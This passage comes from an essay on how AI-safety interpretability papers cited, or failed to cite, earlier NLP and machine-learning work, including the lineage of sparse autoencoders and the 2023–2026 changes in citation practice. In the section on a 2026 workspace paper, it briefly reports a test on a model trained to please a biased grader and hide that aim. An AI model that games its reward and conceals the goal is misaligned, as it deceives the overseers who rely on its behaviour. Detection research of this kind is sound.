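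Casper recalled often hearing people in the safety community advise junior researchers to dive into projects rather than focus much on the literature. Commenters on Casper's post described similar gaps in other areas of safety research. One had seen them in work on value learning, which tries to infer what people want from how they behave. Another thought that people on the Alignment Forum knew little about causality beyond a textbook Judea Pearl wrote in the 2000s.

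The guides can't explain all of the missing citations. All three are from 2023 or 2024, too late to have influenced *Zoom In* in 2020 or Anthropic's papers of 2021 and 2022. They may instead have passed on those papers' omissions. Someone who starts with Anthropic's 2021 paper learns about the precedents it mentions and has little reason to suspect there are others.

Experienced researchers wrote some of the criticized papers. Elhage and colleagues already knew the research on BERT in 2021, and the team behind contrast-consistent search included the NLP researcher Dan Klein. General ignorance of NLP therefore explains newcomers' forum posts better than it explains the best-known papers. Experienced researchers may still have been unaware of work on particular topics, because an expert on attention heads may know nothing about cache models.

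### A different question

Researchers also leave out work they know because they think it addresses another question. Olah has said that the term "mechanistic interpretability" was motivated by an encounter with a senior colleague at Google Brain who, put off by saliency maps, had dismissed all interpretability research as worthless. Olah wanted such sceptics to consider a different approach, which aimed to understand how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

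Others in the community saw their work as separate. Nanda wrote in his 2022 guide that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" from the broader field in its culture and "research taste", among other things. Casper had heard people somewhat dismissively call all other interpretability work "traditional interpretability".

However, Olah was drawing a contrast with saliency maps, which NLP researchers used only occasionally. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, these researchers mainly used attention maps, probing, the geometry of representations, and the analysis of individual neurons. The safety community now uses all of these methods. Doubts about saliency maps were therefore no reason to ignore NLP interpretability.

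The aims did differ, and authors could easily have explained how, as Elhage and colleagues did in 2021. If a paper doesn't mention a literature, readers can't tell whether its authors judged it irrelevant or had never seen it.

### What the authors knew

Each explanation makes a different prediction about what the authors knew when they wrote. The evidence on this is incomplete, but it is enough to rule out a single explanation for all the omissions:

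| Omitted work | What its omitters knew | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Disentanglement research, in *Zoom In* | They mentioned the research but cited none of it | They knew it and didn't think it needed references |
| Arora and colleagues on word senses, in *Toy Models of Superposition* | Gabriel Goh, who commented on a draft, had worked with the idea; the lead authors later said they had missed related work | Unfamiliarity, or a colleague's lapse of memory |
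| Probing, in the paper on contrast-consistent search | They called their own classifier a probe, and one of them was an NLP expert | Not ignorance of the whole field; otherwise unclear |
| Caches and pointers, in the 2022 paper on induction heads | They knew NLP research on attention heads; whether they knew the work on copying is unclear | Unclear |

The first case comes closest to one in which authors knew a literature and didn't cite it. Casper had the same impression of *Zoom In* and its 2017 predecessor, but didn't accuse anyone of hiding their reliance on earlier work. An informal article could mention a subject in passing without a reference simply because citation habits are looser in online writing.

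*Toy Models of Superposition* is the clearest evidence against the idea that the authors left out prior work because they thought it irrelevant. The authors say they missed the work, so they can't have considered and rejected it, and they added it once readers pointed it out.

On this evidence, the most common cause seems to be unfamiliarity with particular lines of research, and separate venues seem to have made it less likely that anyone would notice the omissions in time. But the table covers only a few prominent papers, and the wider literature may be different.

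### How much older work NLP papers cite

Researchers in every field overlook relevant papers, so the accusations need a point of comparison, such as how often NLP researchers themselves cite older work.

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) collected the references of about 71,500 papers in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive, and calculated how many years before the citing paper each cited paper was published. About 62 percent of the cited papers came from the previous five years, and only about 17 percent were more than ten years old. Citations were most common one year after publication, then fell by half about every four years.

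The share of references in NLP papers that were at least ten years old rose to about 30 percent in 2014, then dropped to 17.5 percent by 2021. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop largely to deep learning and the growing number of papers. The number of old references per paper fell less sharply than their share, because reference lists grew by about 42 percent over the same years. For example, 30 percent of a list of 24 references is about seven old papers, while 17.5 percent of a list of 34 is about six. The share fell mainly because NLP authors cited many more new papers.

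Singh and colleagues also mention anecdotes about early-career NLP researchers who call papers "old" after two or three years and see no need to cite them. This resembles the advice Casper heard in the safety community. The most cited NLP papers of recent decades tend to cite work from a narrower range of years than less cited papers do, so the papers newcomers are most likely to see may reinforce the habit.

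A follow-up compared NLP with other fields. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Citation Amnesia*, sampled papers from 20 broad fields and a few subfields of computer science, using a database of about 240 million papers. They calculated the average age of each paper's references and then averaged over the papers in each field:

| Field | Average age of references, in years |
|---|---|
| NLP | 9.4 |
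| Medicine | 9.5 |
| Machine learning | 9.6 |
| Computer science | 10.1 |
| Psychology | 10.7 |
| Mathematics | 11.5 |
| Linguistics | 11.6 |
| History | 14.9 |

NLP is lowest, but its difference from medicine and machine learning is within the statistical uncertainty. The corresponding average in Singh's data was only about six years. The two studies used different collections of papers, so only comparisons within each study are safe.

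Wahle and colleagues also tested whether NLP papers cite recent work simply because there is more of it. Adjusting for the number of papers reduced NLP's decline from its earlier peak only slightly, from 12.8 percent to 10.4 percent. They suggest that pressure to publish, reviewers' preferences and the speed of preprints may also contribute.

A paper that cites mostly recent work hasn't necessarily left out anything important. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this, since only an expert can judge which older papers are good and relevant, and how many are enough. The figures describe a field's citation habits and don't show whether a paper failed to cite particular work that experts consider relevant, which is what the accusations allege.

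### How much NLP cites other fields

An earlier study, *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023), sorted about 3.1 million citations from roughly 77,000 NLP papers into 23 fields. Almost 82 percent went to computer science, which includes NLP itself. Linguistics received 7.6 percent, mathematics 2.8 percent and psychology 2.6 percent. Computer science's share rose from about 54 percent in 1990 to 83 percent in 2020.

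They measured diversity with the index

D = 1 − Σ p_f²

where p_f is the share of citations that go to field f. If all citations go to one field, D is 0, and if they are split equally between two fields, it is 0.5. Between 1980 and 2020, D fell by 0.18 for NLP's outgoing citations, while the average for all fields rose by 0.08.

NLP has also become more inward-looking, as measured by how often its papers cite each other. In 1980, 5 percent of citations in NLP papers went to other NLP papers. The share was 20 percent in 2000 and 40 percent in 2020, and in 2022 it reached the average for all fields.

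These results make it harder to present the safety community as uniquely insular. A linguist could complain that NLP researchers neglect linguistics, much as NLP researchers complain about the safety community. The critics themselves may neglect linguistics less than most of their field, since Saphra and Wiegreffe note that NLP interpretability researchers tend to take an interest in it. Poor citation practice in NLP also would not excuse an omission in safety research.

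### Is the gap larger than usual?

A 2022 paper that omits a cache model from 1990 or a connectionist chapter from 1986 is unremarkable by NLP's standards. Age is a weaker excuse for omitting newer work. Arora's paper on word senses was six years old when *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared. The neural cache was about as old when the paper on induction heads came out, and Khandelwal's study was four years old. If a paper's citations peak after one year and then halve every four years, at age six it still receives about 40 percent as many citations per year as it did at its peak.

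Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions either. The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* had 57 references and the paper on induction heads had 51, while papers in the ACL Anthology have averaged about 21.

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found in *From Insights to Actions* that NLP interpretability wasn't an obscure specialty. They built a network of 185,384 papers from everything published at ACL and EMNLP from 2018 to 2023, plus the papers that these cited or that cited them. They knew the subject area of the conference papers and used a classifier to predict it for the rest. The classifier made many mistakes overall, but was 78 to 88 percent accurate in two checks on interpretability papers.

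Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Among papers from the 2023 conferences, a random interpretability paper has a 57 percent chance of having more citations than a random machine translation paper. Interpretability was also the second most central subject area, after large language models, as measured by how often its papers lie on the shortest path between two other papers in the network.

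Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61 percent of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of those who didn't, 60 percent said interpretability research gave them ideas for their own work. People who volunteer for such a survey probably like the subject more than most, but the citation data support the same conclusion. Other NLP researchers evidently had no trouble finding this literature.

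None of these studies measures how often safety-motivated papers cite NLP interpretability, so nobody can say precisely whether the gap is larger than usual. A fair test would take comparable papers from both communities, have experts list the earlier work each should have cited, and count how much of it was missing. The accusations can't show how common missing citations are, because critics choose papers with conspicuous gaps.

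The documented cases look more like gaps between neighbouring fields than ordinary neglect of old papers. The authors covered some subjects well, such as compressed sensing and attention heads, but missed closely related ones of about the same age. This is surprising because, from 2021, the two communities were studying the same kind of model, so a search for work on transformers or word vectors could have led either community to the other's papers.

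### Uncited blog posts

Safety researchers could make the opposite complaint, that academics fail to cite their blog and forum posts. This probably happens, since many NLP researchers didn't know about the safety community. However, nobody seems to have documented a clear case, as critics have for the safety community's omissions.

Mosbach and colleagues come close to acknowledging the problem when they say that a vast amount of work on mechanistic interpretability has appeared on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and company blogs such as Anthropic's, and that their analysis may miss influential work published there. But this limitation of their data doesn't show that any academic used a post without giving credit.

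Academics have also given credit in some cases. The logit lens, a method for reading a model's unfinished predictions from its middle layers, comes from a 2020 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite that post alongside later conference papers. Mosbach and colleagues credit Anthropic's 2021 paper with the idea of models reading from and writing to a "residual stream", and count this among the influential new metaphors in interpretability. Hobbhahn and Chan report that Nanda's research on grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training data, circulated widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

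Posts that aren't widely shared are easier to miss. An NLP researcher could search the ACL Anthology for most of the field's papers, but no comparable archive covered work scattered across forums, company websites and Slack groups. An academic who overlooked a forum post in 2022 therefore had a better excuse than a safety researcher who overlooked an ACL paper.

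## 2023 to 2026: How citation practice changed

Since 2023, safety-motivated papers on sparse autoencoders have credited the kind of earlier work that the first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* left out. This is the clearest change in the community's citation practice, but its extent is harder to judge because nobody seems to have tracked the community's references over time, and authors can cite an older result without using it.

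### What a count of references can show

The first version of *Toy Models of Superposition* had 57 references, of which 2 (about 3.5 percent) were to papers from the proceedings of ACL conferences and workshops. Two more would have doubled that share, so an apparent trend across a handful of papers could easily be noise.

A paper's topic also affects which work it cites. Olsson and colleagues cited several NLP studies of attention heads in March 2022, six months before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared on a different subject. Comparing only these two papers could make the change of subject look like a loss of interest in NLP among Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic's bibliographies have also listed ACL papers, such as Clark's study of BERT, as preprints, so a count based on the printed venue would miss them.

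Counting references published before 2015 would be even less informative. *Toy Models of Superposition* would get credit for citing classic papers on compressed sensing and sparse coding, but most of the omitted papers that matter to NLP researchers, including Arora's and the one on the neural cache, date from 2016 or later.

A better test is to choose one method with well-documented precedents and check which of those precedents later papers cite. Sparse autoencoders are a good choice because researchers in neuroscience, machine learning and NLP had worked on closely related methods before the safety community took them up.

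### The precedents for sparse autoencoders

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes the strength f_i of each feature and then rebuilds the vector from the features' directions d_i:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + c_i)

x ≈ b + Σ_i f_i · d_i

Training adjusts the directions e_i and d_i and the constants c_i and b to minimise

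loss = (squared error of the rebuilt vector) + λ Σ_i f_i · |d_i|

The second term penalises active features, so most of the strengths are zero for any given input. Olshausen and Field used the same sum to rebuild image patches, apart from the constant b. The main difference is that classic sparse coding searches for the best combination of strengths separately for every x, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to compute one in a single step. The autoencoder therefore needs less computation to process billions of activations, though the combination it finds may be worse.

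Christopher Potts, an NLP researcher at Stanford who co-wrote one of the 2020 papers on activation patching, traces the lineage of sparse autoencoders in the notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a song about interpretability methods from June 2026. He suggests that the original proposal for a sparse autoencoder may be a set of course notes Andrew Ng wrote in 2011. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed another version in 2013, and SPINE later adapted Ng's version to word vectors. If Potts is right about Ng, an informal document from academic machine learning was an important source, much as forum posts later were in the safety community.

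NLP researchers had shown that sparse word vectors were easier to interpret, and had also tested them on language tasks. For example, *Sparse Coding of Neural Word Embeddings for Multilingual Sequence Labeling* (2016) compared several forms of sparse coding, including Faruqui's, as inputs to systems that label the words in a sentence.

The closest precedent is *Transformer Visualization via Dictionary Learning*, which Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Bruno Olshausen and Yann LeCun presented at an NLP workshop in 2021. They applied dictionary learning to BERT's activations, which change with the sentence, unlike the fixed word vectors in Arora's study. They called the dictionary elements transformer factors and interpreted them by looking at the passages where they were strongest. Some factors separated the senses of an ambiguous word, while others responded to sentence patterns or to relationships across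 longer passages. The subtitle describes the activations as a "linear superposition" of these factors.

Yun and colleagues, one of whom had helped invent sparse coding in the 1990s, applied it to transformers more than a year before *Toy Models of Superposition* described this as a future engineering challenge. They did less to test whether BERT uses the factors they found, since their evidence came mostly from inspecting the factors rather than changing them.

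### What the sparse autoencoder papers cite

Two papers brought the method to wide attention in autumn 2023, and both acknowledged earlier work on it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, applied sparse autoencoders to the activations of small language models. Cunningham and colleagues credited sparse dictionary learning to Olshausen and Field and to a 2006 paper by Lee and colleagues, and cited Yun's paper as one of the few earlier attempts to learn such dictionaries from pretrained models.

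In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues decomposed the activations of a one-layer transformer. They described their approach as building on earlier applications of dictionary learning to neural networks, and acknowledged that Cunningham's group had investigated sparse autoencoders independently.

By 2024 these credits had become part of the basic explanation of the method. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton and colleagues, introduces dictionary learning as "a standard method" and cites Yun's paper alongside the two from 2023. For the superposition hypothesis, it cites Arora and Goh as well as the group's own paper. Readers who learned about the method there could therefore find the main precedents through its references.

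Papers by other groups cite a wide range of older work. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) both studied models trained on board games. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity* (2024) asked whether training should push neurons towards single meanings, and *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) looked for features across several layers. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) is a more theoretical paper. The table gives examples rather than complete lists, so it can't show that a paper omitted something:

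| Paper | Examples of older work it cites | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | Olshausen and Field; Lee and colleagues; Yun and colleagues | Neuroscience, machine learning, NLP |
| *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* | Arora and colleagues on word senses; a paper on sparse overcomplete word vectors | NLP |
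| *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity* | SPINE | NLP |
| *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* | Olshausen and Field; Mikolov's word vectors; theory of sparse recovery | Neuroscience, NLP, mathematics |
| *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* | Mairal and colleagues (2009) on dictionary learning; a 2018 use of sparse autoencoders in NLP | Machine learning, NLP |
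| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Makhzani and Frey; Landauer and Dumais (1997) on word meaning; results on when a dictionary is unique | Machine learning, psychology, signal processing |

All but the last of these cite at least one NLP precedent, and the last cites a psychological study that anticipated word embeddings. The papers give different accounts of the method's origins. One starts with the visual cortex, another with machine learning in 2009, and another cites SPINE and Cunningham's paper together as sources for the technique. Such differences are normal for a method that several fields developed under different names, but a newcomer's view of the history still depends on which paper they read first.

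The citations also make it easier to see what newer work added. Templeton and colleagues trained their largest autoencoder, with 33.6 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. About 65 percent of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving roughly 12 million in use. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations.

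The features in *Scaling Monosemanticity* responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Templeton and colleagues could also change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a feature, which neither Arora's study nor Yun's had tested. *Scaling Monosemanticity* was therefore not a rediscovery, since it cited the earlier work and went further.

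### Citing earlier results and using them

Some older results have directly shaped the newer methods. One example is the TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the k strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. Potts points out that the paper that introduced TopK autoencoders to this field took both the rule and the name "k-sparse" from Makhzani and Frey. SPINE had used the same name for Ng's method, which encourages sparsity only through the loss, so even a correct citation can leave a reader unsure which technique "k-sparse" refers to.

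The older theory also identifies a problem that better citations don't solve. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which sparse data determines its dictionary uniquely, but Potts doubts that real models meet them. The standard loss shows one way in which uniqueness can fail. Suppose the correct description of an activation has one feature with a strength of 1 and a direction of length 1. Two features that share that direction, with strengths of 0.5 each, rebuild the activation equally well and have the same penalty:

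λ × 1 = λ × 0.5 + λ × 0.5

The loss is therefore the same whether the autoencoder represents a concept as one feature or splits it in two. A TopK rule favours the single feature, because the split version takes up two of the k places, but it leaves other ambiguities. Researchers who use this theory have a reason to check whether their features stay the same across training runs, as Arora's group did in 2016.

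Sparse autoencoder research has only partly taken up another lesson from the older literature. Zhang and Bowman showed in 2018 that a probe can succeed on an untrained network. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues ran a similar check by also training an autoencoder on a transformer with randomised weights, and found many features that responded to single tokens. But the check didn't become routine. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* that automated interpretability scores were similar for trained and random models, so the earlier warning about probes applies to sparse autoencoder features too.

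Researchers have also started to apply older methods to current models. *ICA Lens* (2026) uses independent component analysis (ICA), a decades-old statistical technique that separates mixed signals into components that are as independent as possible. One case study follows how the representation of "bank" breaks down into components at each layer, in a paragraph that uses the word twice for a financial institution and twice for the side of a river. This is close to Arora's question about "tie", but with a vector that changes in context. Potts notes that classical ICA finds no more components than there are dimensions. It may therefore be an alternative to a sparse autoencoder that needs less compute, but it can't separate all the features if a layer has more of them than dimensions.

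*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas, returned to the binding problem from connectionist research. *Toy Models of Superposition*, to which Wattenberg was a core contributor, had set that problem aside. The 2024 paper surveys proposed solutions and argues that finding features is not enough without knowing how models combine them.

The argument has practical consequences for sparse autoencoders. Suppose a network represents a red circle followed by a blue square by applying one matrix, A, to the first object's features and another, B, to the second's:

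s = A(red + circle) + B(blue + square)

The sum shows which colour goes with which shape, but "red" now has two directions, A·red when it describes the first object and B·red when it describes the second. A sparse autoencoder may list these as two unrelated features. With 1,000 properties and four such positions, it could find 4,000 features where a person would count 1,000. The older literature therefore gives researchers a specific error to look for, as well as a source to cite.

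### The workspace paper of 2026

In July 2026 a team at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which uses earlier work more extensively than the group's first papers did. The team searched for internal representations of concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They compared these representations with the global workspace, a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes.

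They built their method, the Jacobian lens, from several existing ones. The logit lens reads a middle layer's vector as if it were the model's final one. This works only if both layers represent words along the same directions. The Jacobian lens first multiplies the vector h by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand texts:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

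W_U is the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token, and norm rescales the vector. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the vector unchanged. For example, say the first number in the final layer's vector stands for "fake" and the second for "real", and the later layers swap the two numbers. The logit lens decodes a middle-layer vector of (3, 0) as "fake", while the Jacobian lens swaps the numbers first and decodes it as "real".

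The related-work section explains where each part of the method came from. Reading out intermediate states comes from the logit lens, the correction for each layer from the tuned lens, and the averaging from work by Hernandez and colleagues. The team also adopted a technique for translating a model's weights into words from an ACL paper by Guy Dar and colleagues. Readers can see that the new parts are which effect the matrix measures and how the team used the matrix.

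The team also compared the Jacobian lens with older methods. In a model trained to please a biased grading system and hide that aim, the Jacobian lens picked out "reward" and "bias" at the start of answers to three kinds of prompt, while the logit lens picked out neither. In another test, an automated investigator did slightly better with the Jacobian lens than with sparse autoencoders on four questions and worse on one. This second result is less reliable because the correct answers came from another of Anthropic's interpretability tools.

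The older mathematics also appears in the paper, which calls the set of word directions a "sparse frame", a term that a reader had suggested to the *Toy Models of Superposition* team. The binding problem remains unsolved here too. According to the paper, a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows which concepts are present but not how the model connects them.

For *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic also invited responses from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who had helped to develop the workspace theory it had borrowed. It invited four researchers who study AI consciousness as well, and Neel Nanda, who repeated some of the experiments on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache discussed the work with Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the paper, while it was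 still in progress.

In their first draft, the two neuroscientists objected that the paper hadn't shown ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. The team then added an analysis in which ambiguous evidence remained ambiguous in early layers but quickly resolved to one interpretation in later ones. This was a clear improvement on *Toy Models of Superposition*, for which readers' suggestions came too late to affect the experiments. However, the invited experts came from neuroscience and consciousness research rather than NLP interpretability.

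### Joint papers, workshops and benchmarks

Researchers from the two communities now often write together. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Aaron Mueller and colleagues, 2024) organises the history of interpretability around mediators, the internal components through which an input affects an output. Neurons, attention heads and sparse autoencoder features can all be mediators, so the same framework covers research from both traditions. The co-authors include Yonatan Belinkov, who had criticised *Representation Engineering* the year before, and Samuel Marks, who later joined Anthropic.

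*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had an even broader group of co-authors, including researchers from Apollo Research, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics such as Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger, who had published on the internals of language models at NLP venues. Stephen Casper, who two years earlier had accused the community of renaming old ideas, was also a co-author. In the same year, Williams and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability broadly enough to include earlier NLP research.

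Joint authorship makes it more likely that someone will notice a missing reference before publication. It doesn't show that citation practice has changed in the coauthors' other papers, and people who agree to write a survey together are probably among the most willing to read each other's work.

Contact at conferences has grown too. BlackboxNLP held a panel on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, and the machine learning conference ICML hosted a workshop on it in 2024. By 2025 the communities were also sharing tests. Mueller, Geiger, Wiegreffe and colleagues, including Belinkov, published MIB, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, and BlackboxNLP based a competition on it that year.

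One part of MIB tests whether a method can find the components that matter for a task, and the other tests whether it can find where a model stores a particular variable. On the second part, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. The best method was distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Potts and colleagues had developed. It learns which direction to change by checking whether each change has the predicted effect on the output. The benchmark and this method share an author, so independent tests would be valuable. Still, a common benchmark makes it harder for either community to ignore the other's results.

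Safety researchers also publish in more academic venues than they did in 2022. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* went through open peer review and appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. Anthropic still publishes on its own website first, but it posted *Scaling Monosemanticity* to a preprint server in May 2026, two years after its release. This makes the paper easier to find in academic searches but doesn't add peer review. Anthropic also still publishes informal updates, and its June 2026 update included early work on a new type of sparse autoencoder.

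### Accusations since 2025

Potts makes the most specific recent complaint about credit, writing in the notes to the song that Ng, Makhzani and Frey, and the SPINE team "deserve much more credit" than they received while sparse autoencoders were fashionable. To Potts's knowledge, SPINE was the first to use a sparse autoencoder to understand learned representations of language.

Potts doesn't name a paper that should have cited them, so the complaint is mainly about recognition. As the table shows, at least one paper cited SPINE and another cited Makhzani and Frey. But a reference in a long list may do little for a method's reputation. Potts often met junior researchers who thought that sparse autoencoders were the only possible approach to interpretability, which suggests that better reference lists hadn't made newcomers aware of other approaches.

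According to Potts, most negative results about sparse autoencoders had little influence until prominent members of the safety community began to criticize the method. If so, the community had become better at citing outsiders' methods than at acting on their criticism. Potts has a stake in the question, having co-written AxBench, a 2025 benchmark on which simple methods steered language models better than sparse autoencoders did. A later paper replied that sparse autoencoders can outperform those methods.

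In the same notes, Potts also credits Vig's team with the first use of activation patching on neural networks, and writes that Geiger then "independently rediscovered" it while building on earlier work about causality. Potts and Geiger learned of Vig's paper before they published their own in 2020 and cited it extensively. Vig and Geiger both worked in NLP and arrived at the method within months of each other, so a separation between research communities does not explain the rediscovery. Geiger and Potts called the technique an interchange intervention, Meng's group called its version causal tracing, and Potts believes that a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues introduced the term "activation patching".

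*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) partly answers Tim Davidson's 2024 complaint about rediscovered manifolds, or curved shapes. Gurnee and colleagues studied how a Claude model decides where to break a line of text. They found that the model represents the character count along a curve, and they compared the features on it to place cells, neurons that respond when an animal is at a particular location. They also found that attention heads twist the curve to estimate the space left on the line, and they checked their explanation by intervening on the model. The curved shape has precedents, but explaining how the model computes with it goes well beyond finding such a shape.

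Much of the recent criticism concerns whether interpretability methods work, rather than whether papers cite earlier work. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. They pointed out that Google DeepMind had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority that March. Hendrycks had co-written *Representation Engineering*, itself a target of the earlier accusations. In December 2025 a group led by Nanda proposed what they called a pragmatic approach, which gives up on completely reverse engineering large models and pursues more immediate goals.
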